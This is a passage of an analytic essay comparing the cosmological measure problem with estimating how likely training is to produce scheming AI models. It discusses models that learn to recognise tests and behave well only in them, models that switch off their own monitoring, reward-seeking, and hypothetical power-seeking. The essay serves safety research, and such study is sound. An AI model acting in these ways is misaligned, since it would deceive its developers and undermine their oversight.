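Physicists have a standard method for calculating how often one kind of universe turns into another, but they disagree about J_i. Two leading proposals for J_i differ in the sign of an exponent, which makes their predictions drastically different. Friedrich and colleagues think that observation already counts strongly against James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's proposal, because it favours the shortest period of inflation that allows life. Friedrich and colleagues' own method also needs an extra assumption to handle universes of zero energy, where the number of observers can become infinite again.

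In a training run, the initialization distribution corresponds to J_i, and the developer knows it exactly because her code specifies it. Cosmologists would still have to discover or assume J_i, even if everyone accepted the rest of the proposal.

### Stopping before equilibrium

Most measures assume that eternal inflation has lasted long enough for the proportions of the different vacua to stabilize. *Accessibility Measure for Eternal Inflation* (Khoury 2019) considers the case where it has run for a much shorter time. We would then expect to live in a vacuum that is easy to reach early, even if it is rare in the long run.

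The difference can be large, as an invented example with three states shows. Everything begins in state S. Each step moves 9% of S to A and 1% to B. Each step also moves 0.1% of A to B, but only 0.001% of B back to A. After 50 steps, A has about 86% of the total and B about 14%. After 10,000 steps, B has 99%, and its share no longer changes.

Khoury's accessibility measure gives more weight to vacua that can be reached quickly. In its simplest version, this is judged by the average time a random walk through the vacua takes to first reach a given vacuum. The measure favours vacua at the bottom of a "funnel", where nearly every downhill route leads to them. It also makes testable predictions. Our vacuum should last about 10^130 years, which is compatible with current estimates, and the discovery of certain new particles would show that we don't live in a favoured region.

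An average over starting points needs a weight for each one. Khoury uses the proportions that the vacua would have after an extremely long time, which he defends as a cautious choice, and he doesn't claim that his measure is unique. He gives four definitions of it that are equivalent in a multiverse without dead-end vacua but disagree when there are dead ends. For that case, he continues with the definition that is easiest to extend.

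Khoury and Wong (2021), in *Early-Time Measure in Eternal Inflation*, take the idea further and accept that the result depends on how the multiverse began. They assume it began in high-energy vacua. If we live early, Boltzmann brains are no longer a problem, because they take far too long to form.

In *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, Khoury and Wong compare two assumptions about when our pocket universe formed. Either all times are equally likely, or each time's probability is proportional to the volume of space, which makes later times more likely. They calculate that our observations favour the first assumption by an exponentially large factor if vacuum decay rates meet certain conditions. But they still apply the principle of indifference to the starting vacuum.

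Volume in parameter space resembles the settled proportions in the three-state example. It would be the right guide to where training ends if training moved among the low-loss settings, with no bias toward any of them, for long enough that its starting point stopped mattering. Developers stop training long before that. If SGD finds solution A quickly but solution B fills far more space, most runs that stop after 50 steps will end in A.

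Some networks fit their training data early but learn to handle new examples only much later, a phenomenon called grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle. In these networks, the usual training methods can "cool" the weights too quickly and trap them in solutions that generalize badly. So two developers who use the same network and data but stop training at different times could get different kinds of model.

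Khoury and Wong have to hypothesize that we live early, while a developer decides when to stop training. But the comparison with cosmology doesn't show whether SGD reaches schemers early, late or never, so she would have to look at the models to find out.

### What twenty runs can show

Suppose she trains 20 models with different seeds, tests them all and finds no schemers. If schemers make up a share p of the outcomes and the tests never miss one, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^20. That falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 14%. She would need 299 runs without a schemer to lower that limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%, the figure that Belrose and Pope suggest for the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously.

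Imperfect tests weaken the result quickly. If each schemer has a 50% chance of being caught, the chance of finding none is (1 − p/2)^20, and the limit doubles to about 28%. If the tests catch a quarter of schemers, it rises to 56%. If they catch fewer than about 14%, 20 clean results set no limit, because they would not be surprising even if every model were a schemer.

These figures are right only if the tests catch each schemer independently of the others. But models from the same recipe may well have the same ability to recognize a test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tests catch every schemer and a 50% chance that they catch none. Even if all 20 models were schemers, she would have a 50% chance of finding nothing, and a thousand more runs wouldn't lower that chance.

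Attempts to fix a model's bad behaviour can teach it to recognize tests. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe developers who keep seeing bad behaviour in their tests and end up training the model on something very similar to the tests. The model may then learn to behave well only in tests, or get better at noticing them. They think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers also can't safely run the most direct test, which would be to give a model a real opportunity to seize power and see whether it does.

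Repeated training runs show only how much the outcome varies by chance. Someone who puts the probability of scheming at 25% might mean that one run in four produces a schemer, in which case 20 runs would have a 99.7% chance of producing at least one. Or they might be unsure about the training recipe, and think there is a one-in-four chance that nearly every run produces a schemer. The first run would then be almost as informative as all 20, provided that the tests for scheming worked.

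Even 20 runs would be a lot for the models that people worry about most, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and each full-scale run takes an enormous amount of computing. Developers can repeat runs with small models, but those may lack the abilities that scheming requires, which raises the question again of which class a model belongs to.

### Choices that nobody makes at random

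P(K) is the probability for one recipe, and developers don't choose recipes at random. They select the data, design the rewards, look at the results and change whatever they dislike. Peleg and Hein's experiment shows how much a seemingly technical choice like the scale of the starting weights can matter. A developer who changes her rewards after a bad test result has a new P(K), and her earlier runs are only indirect evidence about it.

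To estimate how likely next year's models are to be schemers, whoever builds them, we therefore have to assign probabilities to recipes as well. We can base these probabilities on what companies have done and say they will do, which is better than treating all recipes as equally likely. But companies don't choose recipes at random, so the probabilities are judgments, and reasonable people can disagree about them.

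P(K) is also undefined until we say which models belong to K. That is easy for "reads at least 90% of new digits correctly" and hard for "has a goal of its own". Researchers who try to measure goals disagree along the same lines as those who debate goal realism, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Treating goals as descriptions can't settle the matter by itself, because we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of goals. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that we could describe any model as wanting, in each situation, to do exactly what it does there. That description is always true, so it predicts nothing. We can avoid some of the difficulty by defining K through behaviour, for example as all models that would switch off their monitoring in at least one of a thousand specified situations. P(K) then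 has a definite value, even if it is hard to measure. But that value depends on which situations we list, and we may leave out the ones that matter most because nobody thought of them.

### What training rewards

Since nobody can measure P(K) for schemers yet, some researchers try to work out what training would favour. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. To predict which patterns will control the finished model, they ask which ones would make the model act in ways that keep those patterns in place.

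Their example is an AI that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes, plus a score from another model that judges the work. Suppose some of the tests contain mistakes. A model that only wants to do what its developers intended will sometimes write correct code and lose reward for it, so training works against that motive to some extent. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of model that could earn the highest possible reward:

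- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the finished model behaves.
- A schemer earns reward for the sake of some other, long-term goal.
- A "kludge" has a patchwork of narrower motives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing the judge.

This way of reasoning improves on counting because we can judge a motive unlikely on the grounds that it loses reward, without listing all possible motives and deciding how to weight them. It also relies on something developers can inspect and change, since they can correct the faulty tests.

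But if all three earn the maximum reward, training leaves the odds between them unchanged, just as it does for two programs that always give the same answers. Mallen and Shlegeris call the considerations that then decide between them "implicit priors". Some of these are based on how training works, such as the time a schemer's extra reasoning takes, but the list also includes the counting argument for schemers. One commenter objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they start from the probabilities that the network itself gives to different solutions. That seems right. Reward can rule out some motives, but we need some other way to choose between those that remain.

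Training also selects for reward less strongly than the simplest version of the argument assumes. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect the first dangerously capable models to earn the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. A model that tries a cheat early, gets caught and loses reward may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have worked. If such accidents are common, the outcome depends on the whole course of training, and Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their approach would then be of little use.

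Another commenter pointed out that developers shape motives with text as well as rewards, by training models on descriptions of how they should behave or on examples the models write themselves. The commenter thought this was the most promising method available and that it didn't fit well into an argument about reward. The reply was that the argument covers any process that strengthens some patterns and weakens others. That is true, but the more complicated the process is, the harder it is to say which patterns it strengthens.

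Some of the predictions are testable. Developers could offer a model high reward for doing something harmful and make clear that the offer is real. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A schemer should refuse if accepting would give it away, and so should a model with the motives its developers intended. The test could therefore distinguish reward-seekers from the other two, but not schemers from models with the intended motives.

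A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that framework's most important omission is how an AI's reflection on its own motives changes them, and that such reflection might turn out to be their main cause. It adds that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from what evolution selected, and predicts something similar for AI models once they can remember more, learn continually and communicate with each other. Their motives may then keep changing while people use them. P(K) describes a model at the end of training, so even a perfect estimate of it would not be enough to predict the same model's motives a year later.

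## What can be said when no measure is justified?

Nobody can yet measure P(K) for schemers, and cosmologists can't agree on a measure for the multiverse. Norton (2010) argues in *Cosmic Confusions* that picking one anyway would add information they don't have. In his view, the possible answers to some questions have no probabilities, and we need another way to describe how well the evidence supports them.

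### Support that doesn't add up

Norton compares two imaginary multiverses in which Planck's constant, h, which sets the scale of quantum effects, varies from universe to universe. In one, a known random process sets h in each new universe and spreads its values very widely. Any narrow range of values is then improbable, so we have strong evidence that h lies outside it. In the other, we know nothing about how h gets its value, so we have no evidence about whether h lies inside or outside the narrow range.

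Probabilities work for the multiverse with the random process, but not for the one we know nothing about. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1, so a low probability for the narrow range means a high one for everything outside it, and we know nothing that would justify that. Giving the narrow range a probability of 1/2 doesn't help, because we would have to give 1/2 to two other narrow ranges as well, and if the three don't overlap, the total would be more than 1.

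Norton's alternative has only three values. A claim that must be true gets 1, a claim that can't be true gets 0, and every other claim gets the same neutral value, I. He derives this from two requirements. Neutral evidence should support a claim exactly as much as its opposite, and a broad claim should never have less support than a narrower claim that implies it. If S stands for support, then

S(h ≤ 1) ≤ S(h ≤ 2) = S(h > 2) ≤ S(h > 1) = S(h ≤ 1)

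The chain begins and ends with the same claim, so all four claims have equal support.

The principle of indifference leads to the same result. Suppose we know nothing about h, and so are indifferent between h lying from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. We then know nothing about √h either, so we should also be indifferent between √h lying from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. But √h lies between 1 and 2 when h lies between 1 and 4. The interval from 1 to 4 therefore gets the same support as the interval from 1 to 2, which is only part of it. Many philosophers reject the principle of indifference because of results like this one and Bertrand's paradox. Norton keeps the principle and gives up the rule that support adds up.

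If we use probabilities anyway, a guess can turn into a firm conclusion. In Norton's example, a constant has infinitely many possible values and we have no idea which is right. Probabilities over an infinite list must eventually shrink, so suppose we arbitrarily give value number 135 a probability of 0.00095 and value number 136 a probability of 0.00005. Observations then rule out every value except these two. We should now be 95% sure of number 135, although no observation favoured it over number 136. The same thing happens if an honest model and a schemer give the same answers throughout training and we start with arbitrary odds between them.

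Under Norton's rules, the support for 135 and 136 would stay equal. But he admits that nobody has a complete system that can express both neutral evidence and evidence against a claim. This gap is serious because much of what we learn about trained models favours one side at least slightly.

### A million unsupported goals

If each of many claims has neutral support, then so does their disjunction (the claim that at least one of them is true), unless together they cover every possibility. Norton calls denying this the "inductive disjunctive fallacy". People commit it when they give each claim a small probability and add enough of these probabilities to get close to 1.

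Norton's main example is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's answer to why anything exists. Only one possible world is empty, while infinitely many contain something. If all of them are equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is 0. Van Inwagen suspected that something was wrong with this argument and asked to be told what. Norton answers that we have no evidence for any of these worlds, and we don't create evidence by joining them with "or". He finds the same mistake in Nick Bostrom's argument that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

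Carlsmith's strict counting argument has a similar structure, and so does Hubinger's remark that there is essentially only one Christ. Suppose a million goals would make a model scheme and only one would make it honest. If our evidence is neutral about every goal, then the claim that the model has one of the million scheming goals and the claim that it has the honest one both get the value I. The number of scheming goals matters only if each goal has a probability that can be added to the others.

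Norton accepts probabilities where some fact justifies them. A deck of cards doesn't by itself give the ace of hearts a probability of 1/52, he says, but shuffling the deck and dealing a card does. Picking a random seed for training is a kind of shuffle, so a defender could reply that training gives each goal a probability too. But the seed shuffles starting weights and batches, not goals, so it doesn't make all goals equally likely.

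Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, make the same point about a jar in which 43 of 100 marbles are red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but there is no probability of red until someone picks a marble. That probability is 43% only if the person picks without regard to colour and the marbles are well mixed. Even then, red would be more likely if the red marbles were larger, much as SGD may reach one kind of model more easily than another.

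Norton's distinction is also a problem for opponents of the counting argument. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope write that once we reject indifference, little reason remains to worry about schemers. But they would need evidence against scheming to justify their figure of 0.1%, and rejecting indifference only removes a reason to expect it.

They do offer some reasons to think scheming is unlikely. Networks behave like collections of shallower networks, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. These are the right kind of reasons, because they concern how networks learn, but they hardly justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Many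 current models, for example, reason in writing before they answer, so they can build a long chain out of short steps.

### Anywhere from 0 to 1

In *The Measure Problem*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2013) reaches a more drastic conclusion about infinite universes. He imagines infinitely many observers who know exactly what you know. Infinitely many of them will see some result, and infinitely many won't. He argues that you then can't say anything about how likely you are to see that result. If you must give a probability, you can only say that it lies between 0 and 1.

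Pruss illustrates this with infinitely many red and blue balls. An angel tells you that one of them has your name inside, and that you will win a million dollars if that ball is blue. You may arrange the balls but not open them. You could line them up so that red balls appear only in positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the share of red balls would approach zero along the line. But this wouldn't improve your chances, because moving the balls doesn't change which one contains your name. Pruss concludes that the arrangement of observers in space and time doesn't matter either, although every cutoff depends on it.

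Giving every observer the same probability doesn't work either. In an infinite group, that probability would have to be zero. Some mathematical systems allow this, but they have strange consequences. Suppose you and an opponent each receive a positive integer, with all integers equally likely, and the higher number wins. Before looking, you think you have an even chance. But whatever number you see, only finitely many integers are lower and infinitely many are higher, so you become certain that you will lose. You would then accept a side bet that pays you $1 if you lose and costs you $1,000 if you win. Before looking, you know that you will accept this bet once you look, and you expect it to lose you almost $500 on average. You should therefore be willing to pay up to that amount not to see your number.

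Pruss warns that the problem extends beyond cosmology. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people with your memories are about to roll a die. Infinitely many will roll a one and infinitely many won't, so without a measure you can't say that your chance of rolling a one is 1/6. You couldn't make any other everyday prediction either, and all of empirical science would lose its justification. That includes the astronomy that led people to believe in an infinite universe, so any scientific argument for such a universe would undermine itself.

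One reply to Pruss's argument is that a die's shape and the way you throw it give each face the same chance, wherever in the universe you are, so you may not need to compare infinite numbers of people to get a probability of 1/6. This reply doesn't help with questions such as which kind of pocket universe we should expect to live in, because we know of no such process that sets those chances. Pruss's argument doesn't apply to a training run, which has finitely many seeds and produces one model.

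In his later paper on eternal inflation, Norton concludes more mildly that we can still make some predictions, but none that could help us decide whether eternal inflation is true. He compares pocket universes to the tickets in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, where renumbering the tickets shouldn't change anyone's chances. An even number is then no more likely to win than a multiple of ten. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) objects that these negative results also depend on a disputable assumption about chances.

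### An average of simple measures

In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016), Dorr and Arntzenius think that the arrangement of observers matters. They imagine an infinite chessboard of black and white houses, with one person locked in each. If you were one of these people, you would naturally assign a probability of 1/2 to your house being black. But if the arrangement is irrelevant, we can reorder the houses, as with the integers, to get 1/3 or any other fraction. The only way to avoid a contradiction would be to be certain in advance that no such world exists. Dorr and Arntzenius take this as a decisive reason to let the arrangement count.

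They justify the answer of 1/2 by its simplicity. We can get it by counting the houses inside larger and larger circles, whereas a list that gives 1/3 has to make ever longer jumps around the board. More generally, they think reasonable priors, the probabilities we should start from before we have any evidence, favour simple theories about the world and simple ways of working out where in it we are likely to be.

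Sometimes several methods are simple. In another of their examples, houses stand along an endless road, 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. If we count the houses within larger and larger distances of the wall, 100 out of every 101 are in the west. If we add one house on each side at a time, half are in the west. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging the methods' answers, with more weight on simpler methods. If you lived in one of the houses and gave these two methods equal weight, you would be about 75% sure that you lived in the west.

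Cosmologists can use the same approach when a measure fails. Suppose eternal inflation has two equally simple measures. One gives our observations a probability of almost zero, as the proper-time cutoff does, and the other gives them 30%. Averaged over the two measures, the theory gives our observations a probability of 15%. A rival theory that gives them 30% gains only a factor of two over eternal inflation, and within eternal inflation nearly all the weight shifts to the second measure. Our observations would count heavily against eternal inflation only if every simple measure failed.

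This is a good explanation of why cosmologists could drop the proper-time cutoff and keep the theory. It also answers the physicist Paul Steinhardt's objection that inflation predicts nothing until someone adds a measure. But Dorr and Arntzenius don't say how to set the weights, and they admit that simplicity alone isn't enough, since some very simple definitions of "observer" would include rocks.

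They also reject Tegmark's suggestion that nature has one correct measure, which cosmologists have to discover. They treat a measure as part of how we reason about the universe rather than a further fact about it, whereas P(K) is a fact about a training recipe.

We could average over measures of possible models too. The uniform count of functions would lose nearly all its weight, because it gives almost no probability to a network that learns to add. But several of the remaining measures might predict ordinary generalization equally well and still assign different probabilities to schemers. Our averaged probability of a schemer would then depend on the weights we started with, much as the 95% did in Norton's example.

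### When measures agree

We wouldn't need weights if every reasonable measure led to the same conclusion. Some defenders of counting arguments claim that this is true of AI goals. The one-megabyte file example shows that such agreement is possible, since no ordinary change of programming language would reverse its result. But nobody has done the calculation for honest models and schemers.

Saying that most measures agree is much weaker, because we need a measure over measures to say what share of them agree. Three of the five weightings in the three-weight example favoured kind B, but that doesn't make B 60% likely. With weights spread evenly between −L and L, B is larger whenever L is above 10. If all values of L up to 100 are equally likely, 90% of them favour B. If we instead spread L evenly across orders of magnitude, from 0.1 to 1,000, the share is only 50%.

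In May 2026, the blogger who had called this reasoning "a counting argument about counting arguments" debated it with a commenter. The commenter gave a better reason to expect measures to agree, one that doesn't rely on counting them. Of all the possible settings of an enormous network's weights, some would make it superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and a tiny fraction of those would make it friendly. A measure that gave friendly networks a large share would need a lot of specific information about friendliness. The same is true of any other particular goal. As the commenter pointed out, few people would give even odds that a superintelligent AI will spend its time building catgirls (anime characters with cat ears).

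The blogger largely accepted this, but replied that a selection process can supply the information. Training is such a process, and it supplies a lot. The commenter had made up a figure of 1 in 10^9999 to illustrate the share of networks that are friendly. Picking out a share that small takes about 33,000 bits, roughly the size of a 700-word text file. Developers train language models on trillions of words. So the rarity of friendly networks isn't much of an obstacle by itself. Functions that add are also rare, and networks still learn to add.

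Training data help only if they contain information that distinguishes an honest model from a schemer. Trillions of words can rule out nearly every possible network and still leave both possible. The commenter agreed that most of the work is finding out how training changes the odds. In the same made-up example, the chance of a friendly AI rose to about 20% after training on human text and perhaps 50% after further training.

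### What a bet reveals

The blogger also argued that when we are deeply ignorant about an outcome, we shouldn't give it a probability of 50%, and perhaps shouldn't give it any probability. The commenter replied with a bet. Suppose the outcome can't affect you. You get a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone, and pay one cent if it does. It would be absurd to refuse, and anyone who accepts seems to have a probability in mind.

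But accepting the bet shows only that you put the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. Someone who thinks the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 99% would accept too. To get an exact probability from your bets, we would have to find the odds at which you would switch sides, and there might be no such odds. The blogger conceded that bets imply some probabilities, but behaved like someone with a range of them, reluctant to take either side at close to even odds and more willing to bet as the odds became more extreme.

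### Starting from a range

We can still say how strong a piece of evidence is when we start with only a range of probabilities that a model is a schemer. Suppose the model switches off its own monitoring during a test, and suppose 40% of schemers would do this but only 2% of other models. That behavior is then 20 times as likely if the model is a schemer. This factor, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the model is a schemer, whatever they were before.

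Suppose people's priors range from 0.001, Belrose and Pope's figure, to 0.9. A prior of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, which the test raises to 20 to 999, or a probability of about 0.02. A prior of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the test raises to 180 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

| Probability before the test | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | 0.02 |
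| 0.25 (Carlsmith's estimate) | 1 to 3 | 20 to 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 180 to 1 | 0.99 |

Everyone can agree that the test multiplied the odds by 20 and still disagree about whether the model is probably a schemer. The range of probabilities is slightly wider than before the test, but more evidence of the same kind would narrow it. After three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, even the prior of 0.001 would lead to a probability of about 0.89.

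However, people also have to agree on how often schemers and other models would switch off the monitoring. If schemers usually recognize the test and only 2% of them switch it off, the same rate as other models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result isn't evidence either way.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that most evidence about AI catastrophe has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't can both explain everything that has happened so far. They may also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. If a new model finds many unknown flaws in software, for instance, one side might see a growing danger and the other a useful tool for defenders.

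A commenter on the post disagreed, giving the example of aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor and who see one the size of the Moon heading towards them. The aliens know enough physics to be confident about what will happen. The commenter thought that we could likewise learn enough from what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics. The post's author replied that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe. The reply is fair if the rival views predict the same things. The author suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that both would interpret in the same way, so that they accept the same likelihood ratio for the evidence.

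Ranges of probabilities also have problems. Someone who starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1, as Pruss would allow, can never learn anything, because no finite likelihood ratio moves a probability of 0 or 1. Leaving out those two values doesn't help, because some priors are so close to them that the range still stretches almost from 0 to 1 after any amount of evidence. So we have to choose less extreme limits, such as 0.001 and 0.9, and defend them. Norton objects to representing neutral evidence with sets of probabilities at all, because every probability in the set still fails to distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it.

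### Deciding with a range

A wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose a developer gains 10 by releasing the model if it isn't a schemer and loses 1,000 if it is, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that it is a schemer, the expected value of releasing it is

10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

This is positive only if p is below about 1%. Someone with a prior of 0.1% would have released the model before the test, but the result raises even that person's probability to 2%, so everyone in the range now agrees that the developer should hold the model back.

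If the loss were only 100, releasing the model would be worthwhile at probabilities below about 9%, so people whose probabilities fall on either side of that figure would disagree about releasing it. One rule for such cases is to choose the option whose worst expected value across the range is highest. At the top of the range, releasing the model has an expected value of about −99, while holding it back is worth 0, so under this rule holding it back is the better choice.

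The known weakness of this rule is that it makes the choice depend only on the most pessimistic probability for each option. If a thousand experts had started at 0.001 and one at 0.9, the developer would still have to hold the model back. The rule can also lead her to turn down a certain gain. Suppose she is offered a bet that pays $15 if the model is a schemer and costs $10 if it isn't, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Taking both would earn her $5 whether or not the model is a schemer. But each bet has a worst expected value of nearly −$10, so she refuses both if she applies the rule to each separately. She can avoid this by evaluating the bets together, provided she knows the second one is coming.

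She could average the experts' probabilities instead of using the worst one. But then she would need a weight for each expert, and the decision could depend on the weights she chose.
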